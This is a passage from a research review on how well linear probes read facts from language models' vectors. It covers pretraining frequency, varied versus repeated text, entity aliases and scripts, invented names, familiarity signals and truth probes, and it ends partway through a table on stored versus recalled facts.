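Merullo and colleagues also found that causality averages more than 0.9 above about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most exposure, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The thresholds held throughout training. Even after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through, a relation that had passed the threshold very likely had a good linear map. This makes it less plausible that relations become linear simply because the model as a whole has had more training.

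Relations above these thresholds almost certainly have a good linear map, but some below them had one too, so 1,000 isn't a minimum.

The study also can't show that the counts cause the linearity, because nobody retrained OLMo with different counts, and relations differ in other ways, such as the number of possible answers. Many countries share an official language, for example, while almost every person has a different father. With OLMo-3-7B, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* found that linear maps matched the model on 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of fathers. Across 28 relations, the average number of subjects per answer had a correlation of only 0.36 with this match rate, called faithfulness. The number of possible answers probably matters most at the extremes.

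The same paper offers an explanation that would fit the counts. It measured what a name's vector makes the model ready to produce when no relation is specified. It averaged the Jacobians for other entities of the same type on the prompt "… is known for" and applied the result to the name's vector. The better this readout ranked the model's eventual answers for a relation, the more faithful that relation's linear map was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A relation may thus be linearly readable when the name alone already makes its answers likely. Text that often mentions a subject and an object together would tend to have this effect.

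### What an average hides about a rare subject

Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are averages over relations, and a relation can pass one while most of its facts are rare. Suppose a relation covers 100 people. One of them appears with the right answer 100,000 times, and the other 99 appear with theirs 10 times each. The average is

(100,000 + 99 × 10)/100 ≈ 1,010

The relation is above the threshold for OLMo-7B, although 99 of its 100 facts have only a hundredth of the threshold's number of co-occurrences. A causality of 0.9 also allows a tenth of the edits to fail, and those could all involve the most obscure people. We therefore can't conclude from the thresholds that a fact with 1,000 co-occurrences is readable, or that one with 10 isn't.

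The original results for GPT-J are even less informative about rare subjects. *Linearity of Relation Decoding* tested only facts that the model recalled correctly, which left 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples. The discarded examples very likely included most of the rare subjects.

Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often the items in single facts had appeared in pretraining from how well the linear map fitted. They trained a regression model on some relations and tested it on others. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. For how often a subject and its object appeared together, it barely beat a baseline that always predicts the average.

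The fit can be noisy. For example, Prince William and Prince Harry have the same mother, whose name appears 27,094 times in the Pile, but the regression estimated that count as 5,826 from the results for William and 131 from the results for Harry. The co-occurrence counts are close together, which makes the baseline hard to beat, but these estimates still suggest that the correlation of 0.82 may not hold within a relation.

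The vector for a rare subject may also represent a different entity with a similar name, a problem unrelated to how often the subject's own facts appeared. The dataset lists Barry Sobel as an actor, but when *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability* applied its readout to his name, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For another actor, Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for whistleblowing work. The last few tokens of a name seem to have the most influence on which entity the vector represents.

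For someone like Barry Sobel, how famous other Sobels are may matter more than how many texts are about him. An occupation probe could correctly read "rabbi" from the model's vector for him, and the researcher would count that as an error because he isn't a rabbi. A linear relational embedding that gave "rabbi" could count as faithful if the model also called him a rabbi.

### Stars and their constellations

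The relation between a star and its constellation looks like clear evidence that a model can recall rare facts that no linear map can read. In Merullo and colleagues' data, a star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average. With five worked examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still names the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map's causality score is only 44%. This gap is unusual, since accuracy and causality in the finished model differ by 11 points or less on average. The only other relation with a large gap in the same direction is between a product and its maker, which is also rare in the text.

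Merullo and colleagues do not establish how the model recalls these facts. It might store each rare fact separately, so that its representations of stars in the same constellation share nothing a single linear map could use.

But the model may not need to have stored most of these facts. The dataset includes star names such as "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" is the astronomers' abbreviation for Cancer. A model that has learned the 88 abbreviations can identify such a star's constellation from its name alone, without training text about that star, so the count of 21 co-occurrences has little to do with the answer. Product names often contain the maker's name too, as in "Nissan Leaf".

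This would also help explain the low causality. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability*, the most prominent associations of "rho01 Cnc" were "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", since CNC also stands for computer control of machine tools. The model may link "Cnc" to a constellation only when the prompt requires one, in which case a map from the star's own vector would often fail to recover the constellation. Comparing stars that have proper names, such as Arcturus, with stars whose names contain abbreviations would help decide between these explanations.

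### What a readable fact is good for

A linear probe might pick up structure that the model doesn't use, in which case its failures on rare names would matter only to people who build probes. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* by teaching models new facts that build on old ones.

They took a relation, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random animal. If "crab" replaces Europe, Paris, Munich and every other European place get "crab". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places, using prompts about emblems in an invented novel that never mention continents, and then tested it on the others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can infer it for Munich only by using what it has already stored about the two cities.

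Before this fine-tuning, they trained an ordinary probe to measure how readable each relation was. The probe used the representation of the subject's last token, reduced to 16 dimensions, and they scored it on subjects it had not been trained on. They gave every answer equal weight and subtracted the score of a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

In eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, readability correlated with success on the new facts at 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations. The model's accuracy at recalling the old facts predicted that success less well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the correlation with readability was still 0.79 to 0.86.

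They also controlled for how often the subjects' names appear in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and the correlation remained at 0.85 to 0.91. It was 0.70 to 0.82 when they controlled for frequency, recall, and the numbers of answers and training subjects together. Relations therefore don't become readable and useful merely because their subjects' names appear often.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how closely readability follows subject frequency. Let r be the correlation between readability and success on the new facts, and suppose frequency correlates equally strongly, at a, with both. The correlation after controlling for frequency is then

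(r − a²)/(1 − a²)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.88, which is typical of the eleven models, gives a² ≈ 0.17 and a ≈ 0.4. The values for the other models are between 0.3 and 0.4. These are all well below the 0.66 that Merullo and colleagues found for subject frequency. The calculation doesn't determine whether the correlation is positive or negative, though positive seems far more likely.

The choice of relations may explain some of the difference. Mehri and Schütze required each relation to have at least five answers with at least five subjects each, and only 13 of the 47 relations in the older dataset qualified. If many of the excluded relations were both rare in the text and hard to read, leaving them out would weaken any correlation between frequency and readability.

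The control for frequency is also incomplete because it counts mentions of the subject, whereas Merullo and colleagues found that co-occurrence of subject and object was the better predictor. Frequent co-occurrence could still cause both the readable vectors and the success on the new facts.

The errors on single subjects are especially relevant to whether a probe's failures come from the probe itself. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated the animal back into a continent and compared that continent with the probe's guesses for Munich. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% after the wrong answers were shuffled among the subjects. The model's own three highest-ranked answers before fine-tuning accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. At least some of the probe's mistakes therefore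 reflect something in the vector that also causes errors when the model is fine-tuned.

### Changing how often entities appear

To show that frequency itself has an effect, researchers have to change it and retrain a model. Chan and colleagues did this with small models of 163 million parameters and questions such as which of two countries is larger. They trained the models on 1.1 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% replaced by artificial sentences that answer such questions. In some runs, the countries' frequencies followed the natural, very uneven distribution. In others, the team selected the text so that every country appeared about equally often.

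This experiment tested the models' answers and didn't probe their vectors. Models trained on the natural distribution went through three phases. At first they tended to choose the country they had seen more often. Then they favoured either the first or the last country in the question. Finally, they chose the larger country. When both the web text and the artificial sentences had even frequencies, the first phase almost disappeared and the models learned the correct comparison soonest.

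The larger OLMo-2 models, trained on ordinary text, showed similar phases. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency best predicted the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries by area.

Flattening the distribution changes the content of the text as well as the counts. As Chan and colleagues point out, it may mean removing text about American politics and adding text about fruit in Madagascar. The sentences added for rare countries were new rather than repeated, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of variety.

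Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so a probe for area could score well by reading from the vector how common a country's name is. Such a probe would make its worst mistakes on large countries that are seldom mentioned, and a researcher could easily take those mistakes as evidence that the model lacks knowledge about rarely mentioned countries.

Gottesman and colleagues tracked the exact frequencies in the training data without changing them. They trained twelve models of up to 1 billion parameters on their annotated Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known entities. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than Wikipedia page views. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' result, although Gottesman and colleagues studied single facts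 and tested the models' answers rather than their vectors. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

Even so, the number of shared passages alone did not determine which facts a model learned. Gottesman and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the model encountered each fact. The model newly learned 8% of facts with 1 to 10 shared passages and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000.

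How the passages refer to the entities may explain part of this. For frequent facts, the model was more often right when a larger share of the passages named both entities outright instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". The difference was largest for facts with over 1,000 shared passages. There was no difference for the rarest facts, because their passages named both entities outright whether or not the model answered correctly.

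### The same number of exposures in different words

Allen-Zhu and Li used invented people, so they could keep the number of times a fact appears fixed and change only the text. Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and they varied the sentences' wording and order. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes.

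| What the model read about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography, in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies in different words but the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and random orders | 96.6% |

In every row, the model trained on about 540 biographies per person, either one text 540 times or each of five texts about 108 times. Every person appeared with every attribute equally often, yet accuracy ranged from 4.4% to 96.6%.

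The results of a probe that received only the person's name closely followed the model's question-answering accuracies. The probe was nearly linear, with a classifier and a small trained adjustment to the model's embedding table. The same biographies that let the model answer questions also made the attributes readable from the name.

The order of the sentences explains much of the effect. When the employer always comes fifth, the model can predict it from the birth date, birth city, university and subject of study that precede it. That combination identifies the person as well as the name does, so the model can learn the employer without connecting it to the name. The birth date always came directly after the name, and the model answered 33% of the questions about it correctly even with a single biography per person. Shuffling the sentences only once doesn't help, because the model still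 memorises just one text per person, in one order.

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with biographies in which certain pairs of sentences always kept the same order, though the position of each pair varied. For instance, the university always came before the subject of study. Each person had five such biographies, all worded differently. The probe still read the subject of study much better once the text had mentioned the university, because the model had linked that attribute partly to the university and only partly to the person's name.

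More repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. The team also trained a model with 682 million parameters for 1,350 passes on one biography per person, and it answered almost none of the questions about the test people. Each person had appeared with each attribute 1,350 times, which is above the threshold of 1,000 for OLMo-7B, a model about ten times as large, but below the 4,000 for OLMo-1B, which is closer in size. The two results therefore don't strictly conflict, but there was no sign that the facts were about to become readable with the fixed text.

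The training method also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a similar network to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, varied biographies often didn't help. The network tended to predict a hidden word from the words nearest to it, such as a city from the state after it. Only attributes made up of a single word, or of several unrelated words, remained easy to extract.

The most important result for rare names is that adding varied biographies of some people improved accuracy on others whose own text hadn't changed. The team added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the pretraining data and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies, written by the language model LLaMA, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from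 Wikipedia and books had no such effect.

The model apparently learned from the celebrities to attach attributes to names, and then did the same for people with only one text. A probe may therefore be able to read an obscure person's occupation because of how the corpus describes famous people, provided that the texts are similar in form. The average over a relation would then also be relevant to its rarest members, since many varied mentions of well-known subjects could help the model store facts about the others in a readable way.

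### Repetition and variety

A fact that appears 1,000 times on the web usually appears in hundreds of different sentences, so Merullo and colleagues' counts may partly measure the variety of those sentences. They cite the strength of their correlation as one reason to speculate that the presentation of a fact has little effect, but the correlation would be just as strong if variety had most of the effect and rose with the count.

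Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is the better evidence on this point because it held the count fixed. It shows that variety can determine whether a probe can read a fact from a name. It doesn't show that variety is enough without repetition, since even the people with five different biographies appeared hundreds of times. It also doesn't show how much variety is needed in natural text, where sentences about a person rarely follow one fixed order.

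Repetition and variety may affect different steps. Repetition was enough for the model to store the single biographies in its weights, but variety determined whether it also linked the facts to the name, where a probe could read them.

Obscure people usually have few mentions, and those mentions vary little. Someone with a dozen mentions may owe most of them to copies of the same short notice. If an occupation probe fails on that person, the model may never have stored the occupation, or it may have stored it only as part of the notice. The pretraining count is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A direct test would compare people with equal counts, such as people mentioned in 50 copies of one notice and people mentioned in 50 different articles. Based on Allen-Zhu and Li's results, the probe should do much better on the people with different articles.

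## New names for known things and names for unknown things

A new name and a new thing both have low pretraining counts, so we can't tell from counts alone which of them makes a probe fail. Experiments can separate the two by changing the name while keeping the thing the same, or the reverse.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the name | the person and the facts | "Jack Back" for David Guetta |
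| the content words and their meaning | the grammar | "The brelks drinned the slomps" for "The dogs chased the cats" |
| the name and the thing | the form of the sentence | "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" |

### One person, several names

Nishida and colleagues built their dataset, RedirectQA, from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader from a name like "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. It contains 14,672 facts of 16 kinds, such as people's occupations and birthplaces. Each fact appears under the title of the subject's article and under at least one redirect. The correct answer is the same under every name, so when a model is right under one name and wrong under another, the name is the likely cause.

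In tests of 13 models, spelling variants such as "J M Coetzee" changed the outcome least. Misspellings and other common errors generally changed it more, and aliases and abbreviations changed it most. Initialisms were especially hard, perhaps because the same letters can stand for several things. Long versions of a name worked better, possibly because they contain more clues.

A pilot with a similar dataset measured the size of the effect in Pythia-12B. It compared the model's answers on 14,489 pairs of questions, with the usual name in one question of each pair and another name in the other.

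| | Right under the usual name | Wrong under the usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the other name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Accuracy fell from 49% to 34%. Under the new name, the model got wrong 40% of the questions it had answered correctly under the usual name, and got right 8% of those it had missed. Some of the gains are probably lucky guesses, but a Wikipedia title isn't always the name that works best. In RedirectQA, Pythia-12B gave baseball as the sport of José García Castro, but correctly gave soccer when he was called Pepillo II.

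Nishida and colleagues also tested whether the pretraining count for the exact name predicts accuracy better than the count for the entity under any name. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely one count follows accuracy after removing what the other count can predict. These are the results for four of the ten models whose pretraining text is public.

| Model | Usual name, entity count | Usual name, surface count | Other name, entity count | Other name, surface count |
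|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For all ten models, the entity count adds predictive power beyond the count for the name itself. It would add none if a model stored a separate set of facts for each name, so text that says "Stevie Wonder" seems to help a model answer questions about Stevland Hardaway Judkins.

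The effects are small. Even before controlling for the other count, the entity count explains less than 5% of the variance in Pythia-12B's accuracy. The two counts are also hard to separate for usual names, where the published figures for Pythia-12B imply a correlation of about 0.83, compared with 0.46 for other names. When two counts are so closely correlated, the one that the entity linker measures more accurately may look like the one that matters.

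Shared spelling could explain some of the benefit too. "Nicolas Sarközy" and "Nicolas Sarkozy" share most of their letters, so text with one spelling could help with the other even if the model didn't represent the person separately from his name. The frequency analysis pools all kinds of redirect, so it can't separate these cases from pairs like "Jack Back" and "David Guetta".

Pythia-12B was also poor at judging whether two names refer to the same thing. It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones. For spelling variants, it answered yes for only 31% of the true pairs, although its answers to factual questions changed least when one spelling was swapped for another. A model's ability to give the same answer under two spellings therefore doesn't seem to depend on its ability to answer correctly when asked whether they name the same thing.

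### The same people in two scripts

RedirectQA tests models' answers, not their vectors. The closest probing study is *Same Entity, Different Script* by Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026). They collected two names for each of 601 people, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, with each name in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They asked models whether the two names belong to the same person. They also included a mismatched pair for each matching pair, almost always using someone with the same occupation.

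When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the matching pairs written in Latin letters but only 8.5% of those written in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99% of the mismatched pairs in either script.

The team then trained linear probes on vectors from the Latin-script questions and tested them on Devanagari questions about 120 other people. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on matching and mismatched pairs. Chance is 0.5.

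| Method, for names in Devanagari | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0.525 |
| The model's own answer with a new threshold | 0.879 |
| Probe at the second name | 0.933 |
| Comparison of the two spellings | 0.933 |

The model's answer depends on the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no". Adding a constant to that difference, which the team chose using a separate group of people, closed 87% of the gap to the probe. Most of the failure was therefore an offset, though some signal was also lost. AUROC, the usual measure of signal, is the probability that a random matching pair scores higher than a random mismatched one, and it was 0.037 lower in Devanagari than in Latin letters.

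The probe's score may come from spelling, because a classifier that used only five measures of how similar the two strings are did equally well. Gopal and colleagues therefore built new mismatched pairs from more similar names. On these, a probe on the vectors at the question mark scored 0.908 and the spelling classifier scored 0.796, so the vectors contain information that the five measures miss. However, only 25 of the 120 test people had a mismatched pair about as similar as their matching pair, and the vectors could still reflect subtler spelling clues or how familiar the names are.

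The gap between scripts seems to depend more on how familiar a name's written form is than on how many tokens it is split into. Devanagari names averaged 16.5 tokens in Qwen. Five automatic methods of writing them in Latin letters cut this to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens, but the model's answers didn't reliably improve. The customary Latin spellings did restore the model's performance, but the automatic methods produced them for under 5% of the names.

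*On Entity Identification in Language Models* measured whether the vectors for different names of one entity lie close together. In Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.3 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8, out of a possible 1. Very dissimilar names scored lower. Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, two names for the same basketball team, scored 0.5. The model read every sentence twice before the researchers took the vector, so the rest of the sentence could help identify the entity. An alias on its own would probably score lower.

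If an occupation probe trained on usual names also works on aliases that share no letters with them, the vectors must contain information about the person that doesn't depend on the string. Failure on an alias would be harder to interpret, because the model may have stored the occupation but never learned that the alias belongs to that person.

### Grammar with invented words

Part of speech and sentence structure don't depend on stored facts, so probes for them can be tested on words that have no meaning. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) took English sentences already marked with their grammatical structure and, where possible, replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words in the same grammatical form. The 1,361 invented words look like English and take regular endings. They kept words such as "the" and "with", and called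 the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

The structure of a sentence is a tree that links each word to the words it depends on. Both of their probes predict how many links separate two words. One, the structural probe, learns a matrix B such that

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j

where h_i and h_j are the words' vectors. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The other, the perceptron probe, learns distances from which a standard algorithm can rebuild the whole tree, and its score is the percentage of links it gets right. They trained both on ordinary sentences, using vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences.

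The perceptron probe lost 15.4 points on average across the three models. With BERT's vectors, it still scored 20.4 points higher than with static word vectors that included information about word position. The structural probe was compared with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

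The 53% makes the effect sound larger than it is, because BERT's lead over the baseline was already small. The baseline ignores the words, so it scores the same on both sets of sentences, and the whole change comes from a drop of 0.041 in BERT's correlation.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the probes may be at fault, so they don't conclude that the models lack grammar. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, where they could use meaning as a clue to structure. A fair test would also train them on Jabberwocky sentences, but the researchers had too few invented words for that.

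Some of the drop may come from the test itself rather than from the probe or the model. In "She ate the pizza with a fork", we know from the meaning that "with a fork" describes the eating. In "She drinned the slomp with a brelk", we can't tell whether "with a brelk" describes the drinning or the slomp, but the probe is still scored against the structure of the original sentence, so even a perfect reader would lose some points. The invented words probably also break into unusual fragments, which could put their vectors outside the region the probe was trained on.

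BERT's remaining lead can't come from memorised labels for the invented words, so it must come from what was left in the sentences, mainly word order, endings and words like "the". Success on such sentences is good evidence that a probe detects a pattern more general than any single word. We learn little from it about an occupation probe, which gets little help from such clues.

### Statements about places that don't exist

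Probes for truth predict whether a statement is true from the vectors a model computes while reading it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied how such probes handle statements about cities, medicines and words that don't exist. Their synthetic names, such as "Norminsk", come from a program that imitates the letter patterns of real names. They compared these with statements about fictional things that the models had probably read about, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants. The procedure had three steps:

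1. Train a linear probe to separate true statements from all the others.
2. Relabel the synthetic statements as true, and train the probe again.
3. Count the true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejects.

Relabelling the statements doesn't change the model's vectors, so the number of judgments that flip depends on where the synthetic statements lie relative to the true and false ones. In the first version of the study, relabelling synthetic statements flipped up to 40% of the judgments about word definitions, while relabelling fictional ones flipped at most 8.2%. The team attributed the difference to familiarity.

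The sizes of the groups could also explain this, because relabelling a larger group moves the probe's boundary further, whatever the group contains. The word definitions included 3,500 synthetic statements, 2,448 fictional ones and 2,469 true ones. Synthetic statements also outnumbered fictional ones in the other two domains.

A revision in July 2026 added more models and a second set of synthetic names, whose spelling imitates that of the fictional names. In this version, the probe typically rejected less than 8% of true statements after relabelling in every domain, and less than 2% for cities. Synthetic statements no longer had a consistently larger effect than fictional ones.

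The difference was clearer when the prompt included the changed assumption and the model itself judged the statements. For cities, the typical model withdrew 51% to 53% of its "true" judgments with synthetic statements and 17% to 27% with fictional ones. The evidence that unfamiliar names disturb judgments of truth is therefore much stronger for models' answers than for probes.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) later trained a probe with three classes: true, false and neither. The synthetic statements were the only examples of "neither", and the team interprets a prediction of "neither" as the model suspending belief. But invented names appear in every "neither" statement and in no others, so the probe could learn to detect invented names. The team kept the names in the test set out of training, which stops the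 probe from memorising them but not from learning what unfamiliar names have in common.

By comparison, familiarity gives little help in telling true statements from false ones, because both kinds name real places. A false statement in this data puts a real city in the wrong country, such as Palembang in the Dominican Republic.

Dies and colleagues used the three-way probe to estimate how stable each belief is. They combined each statement P that the probe classes as true with every other statement x that the probe classes as true or neither, in the form "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these x for which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold. Stability averaged about 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word definitions across 12 models.

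The study also compared pairs of statements that the probe rated about equally likely to be true. When a simulated user disagreed, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. The difference was statistically significant in only 11 of them.

Many of the statements x are about invented places, so an unfamiliar name could lower the probe's probability of "true" even when no beliefs conflict. Training partly discourages this, because it labels true statements as true even when a synthetic statement comes before them. Dies and colleagues note that the probe's probabilities need not be the model's degrees of belief, and that synthetic statements cover only one of the situations where a model might suspend judgment.

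### A signal for familiar names

The three-way probe could confuse unfamiliarity with suspended belief only if the vectors show whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that they do. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They classed a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out everything in between. For each direction they computed

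separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best directions worked for all four types of name and were in the middle layers. One that responded to unknown names was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active on "Michael Joordan", so the model can represent a famous person as unknown when the name is misspelt.

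The signal affects the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the vectors of the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost every question. When they changed the weights so that the model could no longer write to that direction, it refused far less often. The second result is better evidence that the model normally uses the signal, because adding a large vector can have effects that never arise in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

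The unknown entities in that study were real ones that the model gave wrong answers about. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) also included invented ones. He tested four Polish Bielik models on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each kind. He trained linear probes on the vector at the end of a question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", before the model began to answer. These are the AUROC scores for athletes.

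| Comparison | Probe, range over models |
|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure | 1.00 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.82–0.91 |
| Famous, with right and wrong answers | 0.58–0.93 |

The probe separated famous from obscure people almost perfectly. Both groups have real names, so the probe wasn't just detecting odd strings. But it could also distinguish obscure people from invented ones, so either the vectors still reflect something about the invented strings or the models encode a little information about the obscure people.

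The result in the last row depends on the model and on how many of its five answers had to be right. In three of the eight usable comparisons, the probe did worse than a probe trained on shuffled labels. The largest model answered correctly all five times for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none, although the probe recognised famous names almost perfectly in both models. A vector can therefore show that a name is familiar without showing whether the model will get the facts right.

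Familiarity also changes the overall pattern of activity inside the model. Brzezinka measured how concentrated that activity is among the units of an MLP layer. If a_i is the activity of unit i, the measure is

Σ p_i², where p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j²

This measure of how concentrated activity is equals 1 if a single unit is active and 0.01 if 100 units are equally active. Either this number or a related one separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.946 in every model, without any training. A probe could easily pick up a signal this widespread by accident.

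Famous names are easy to tell from invented ones, so a follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used 1,200 real Polish entities at ten levels of Wikipedia readership and 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each of four families, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.859 to 0.934. A classifier that saw only the letters of the names reached 0.786, so the two groups can largely be separated without a language model.

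The score also rose with readership, but mostly in models that had trained on a lot of Polish text. The rank correlation between score and readership was 0.57 for Bielik-11B and 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Neither model's design or tokenizer changed, so the additional text must have caused the increase.

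### When familiarity passes for truth

One use of truth probes is to detect false answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about famous people and 10 of 100 about obscure people. Suppose also that a probe detects only whether the person is famous, but its designer believes it detects whether the answer is true.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | The probe's verdict | Accuracy |
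|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 80 | 20 | always "true" | 80% |
| Obscure people | 10 | 90 | always "false" | 90% |
| Everyone | 90 | 110 | | 85% |

The probe has an overall accuracy of 85% and an overall AUROC of about 0.85, but within each group its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer in the group the same score. It accepts all 20 false answers about famous people, which are probably the ones readers find most believable, and rejects all 10 correct answers about obscure people.

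Real detectors show a similar weakness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on what a model has stored about the subject from those that don't. On the first kind, such as giving the city where a person worked as her birthplace, detectors that read LLaMA's internal states had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69. The paper concludes that such detectors mostly detect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true.

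A truth probe that scores well on a topic it wasn't trained on may still be detecting familiarity. Researchers often take such a score as a sign that the probe has found something general, but a probe for familiarity can generalise too. In the Bielik models, a probe trained to recognise familiar names of one type, such as athletes, had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on the other types. A better safeguard is to use true and false statements about the same entities, as Dies and colleagues did with cities, or to report the AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar entities.

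A probe may treat a true statement about something obscure like a statement about something invented. In the revised study of relabelled statements, the true statements that probes or models stopped accepting often involved rare words such as "ptomaine" and "nard". This pattern appeared in 15 of the 21 models, more than any other pattern the team identified, though they describe the analysis as exploratory.

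An occupation probe, like a probe for a country's area, can go wrong by relying on how common the name is. If most of the famous people in the probe's training set are footballers, it may label a famous chemist a footballer, even if a differently trained probe could find the right occupation in the model's vector for her.

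## Rare facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model can recognise a name and still get the facts about it wrong. It can also fail to recall facts about a rare person that are stored in its weights. Saying that a model doesn't know a fact can therefore mean either that the fact isn't stored or that the model can't recall it. An occupation probe's failure on a rare name is ambiguous in the same way.

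### From the weights to the answer

According to Wikipedia, three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson founded the Scottish band Love and Money. A model pretrained on this article might still answer "footballer" when asked what Bobby Paterson did for a living.

The fact may not be stored in the weights, because one pass over an article changes them only slightly and later training can undo the change. If the fact isn't stored, the model can't supply Paterson's name even when the prompt contains the rest of the article.

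The model may also have stored the fact, but processing the words "Bobby Paterson" doesn't bring it into the vector at the last token. The model might complete the article's sentence correctly and still have nothing about music in that vector. This happened in models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed-order biographies of invented people.

The vector may also contain the occupation in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Or the probe may correctly predict "musician" while the model outputs "footballer", perhaps because a better-known namesake has more influence on the output.

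A model doesn't have to go through these stages in order. It can look up the occupation at the end of the question, without first storing it in the vector at the name. A probe on the name can therefore fail even when the model answers correctly.

### Testing storage with the original text

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had stored facts by looking only at their outputs, so they could include commercial models whose weights are secret. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including the one about Bobby Paterson, and gave each model two tasks per fact. In one, the model continues the article from just before the answer ("… along with bassist"). In the other, it reads the same text and then answers a question about the bassist's name.

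To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist of Love and Money in different wordings, and two ask which band Bobby Paterson formed with members of Friends Again. The model answered everything eight times. If c of the answers to a question are correct and i are incorrect, its grade is g = c/(c + i), and the definitions are:

- stored: g > 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the article
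- recalled: g > 0.5 on all four questions without it

They measured recall both with and without thinking, which is text that a model generates for itself before it answers. They measured storage only without it. These are the results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts. The rows add up to slightly less than 100 because a few facts failed the storage test but models could still recall them with thinking.

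| Model | Not stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
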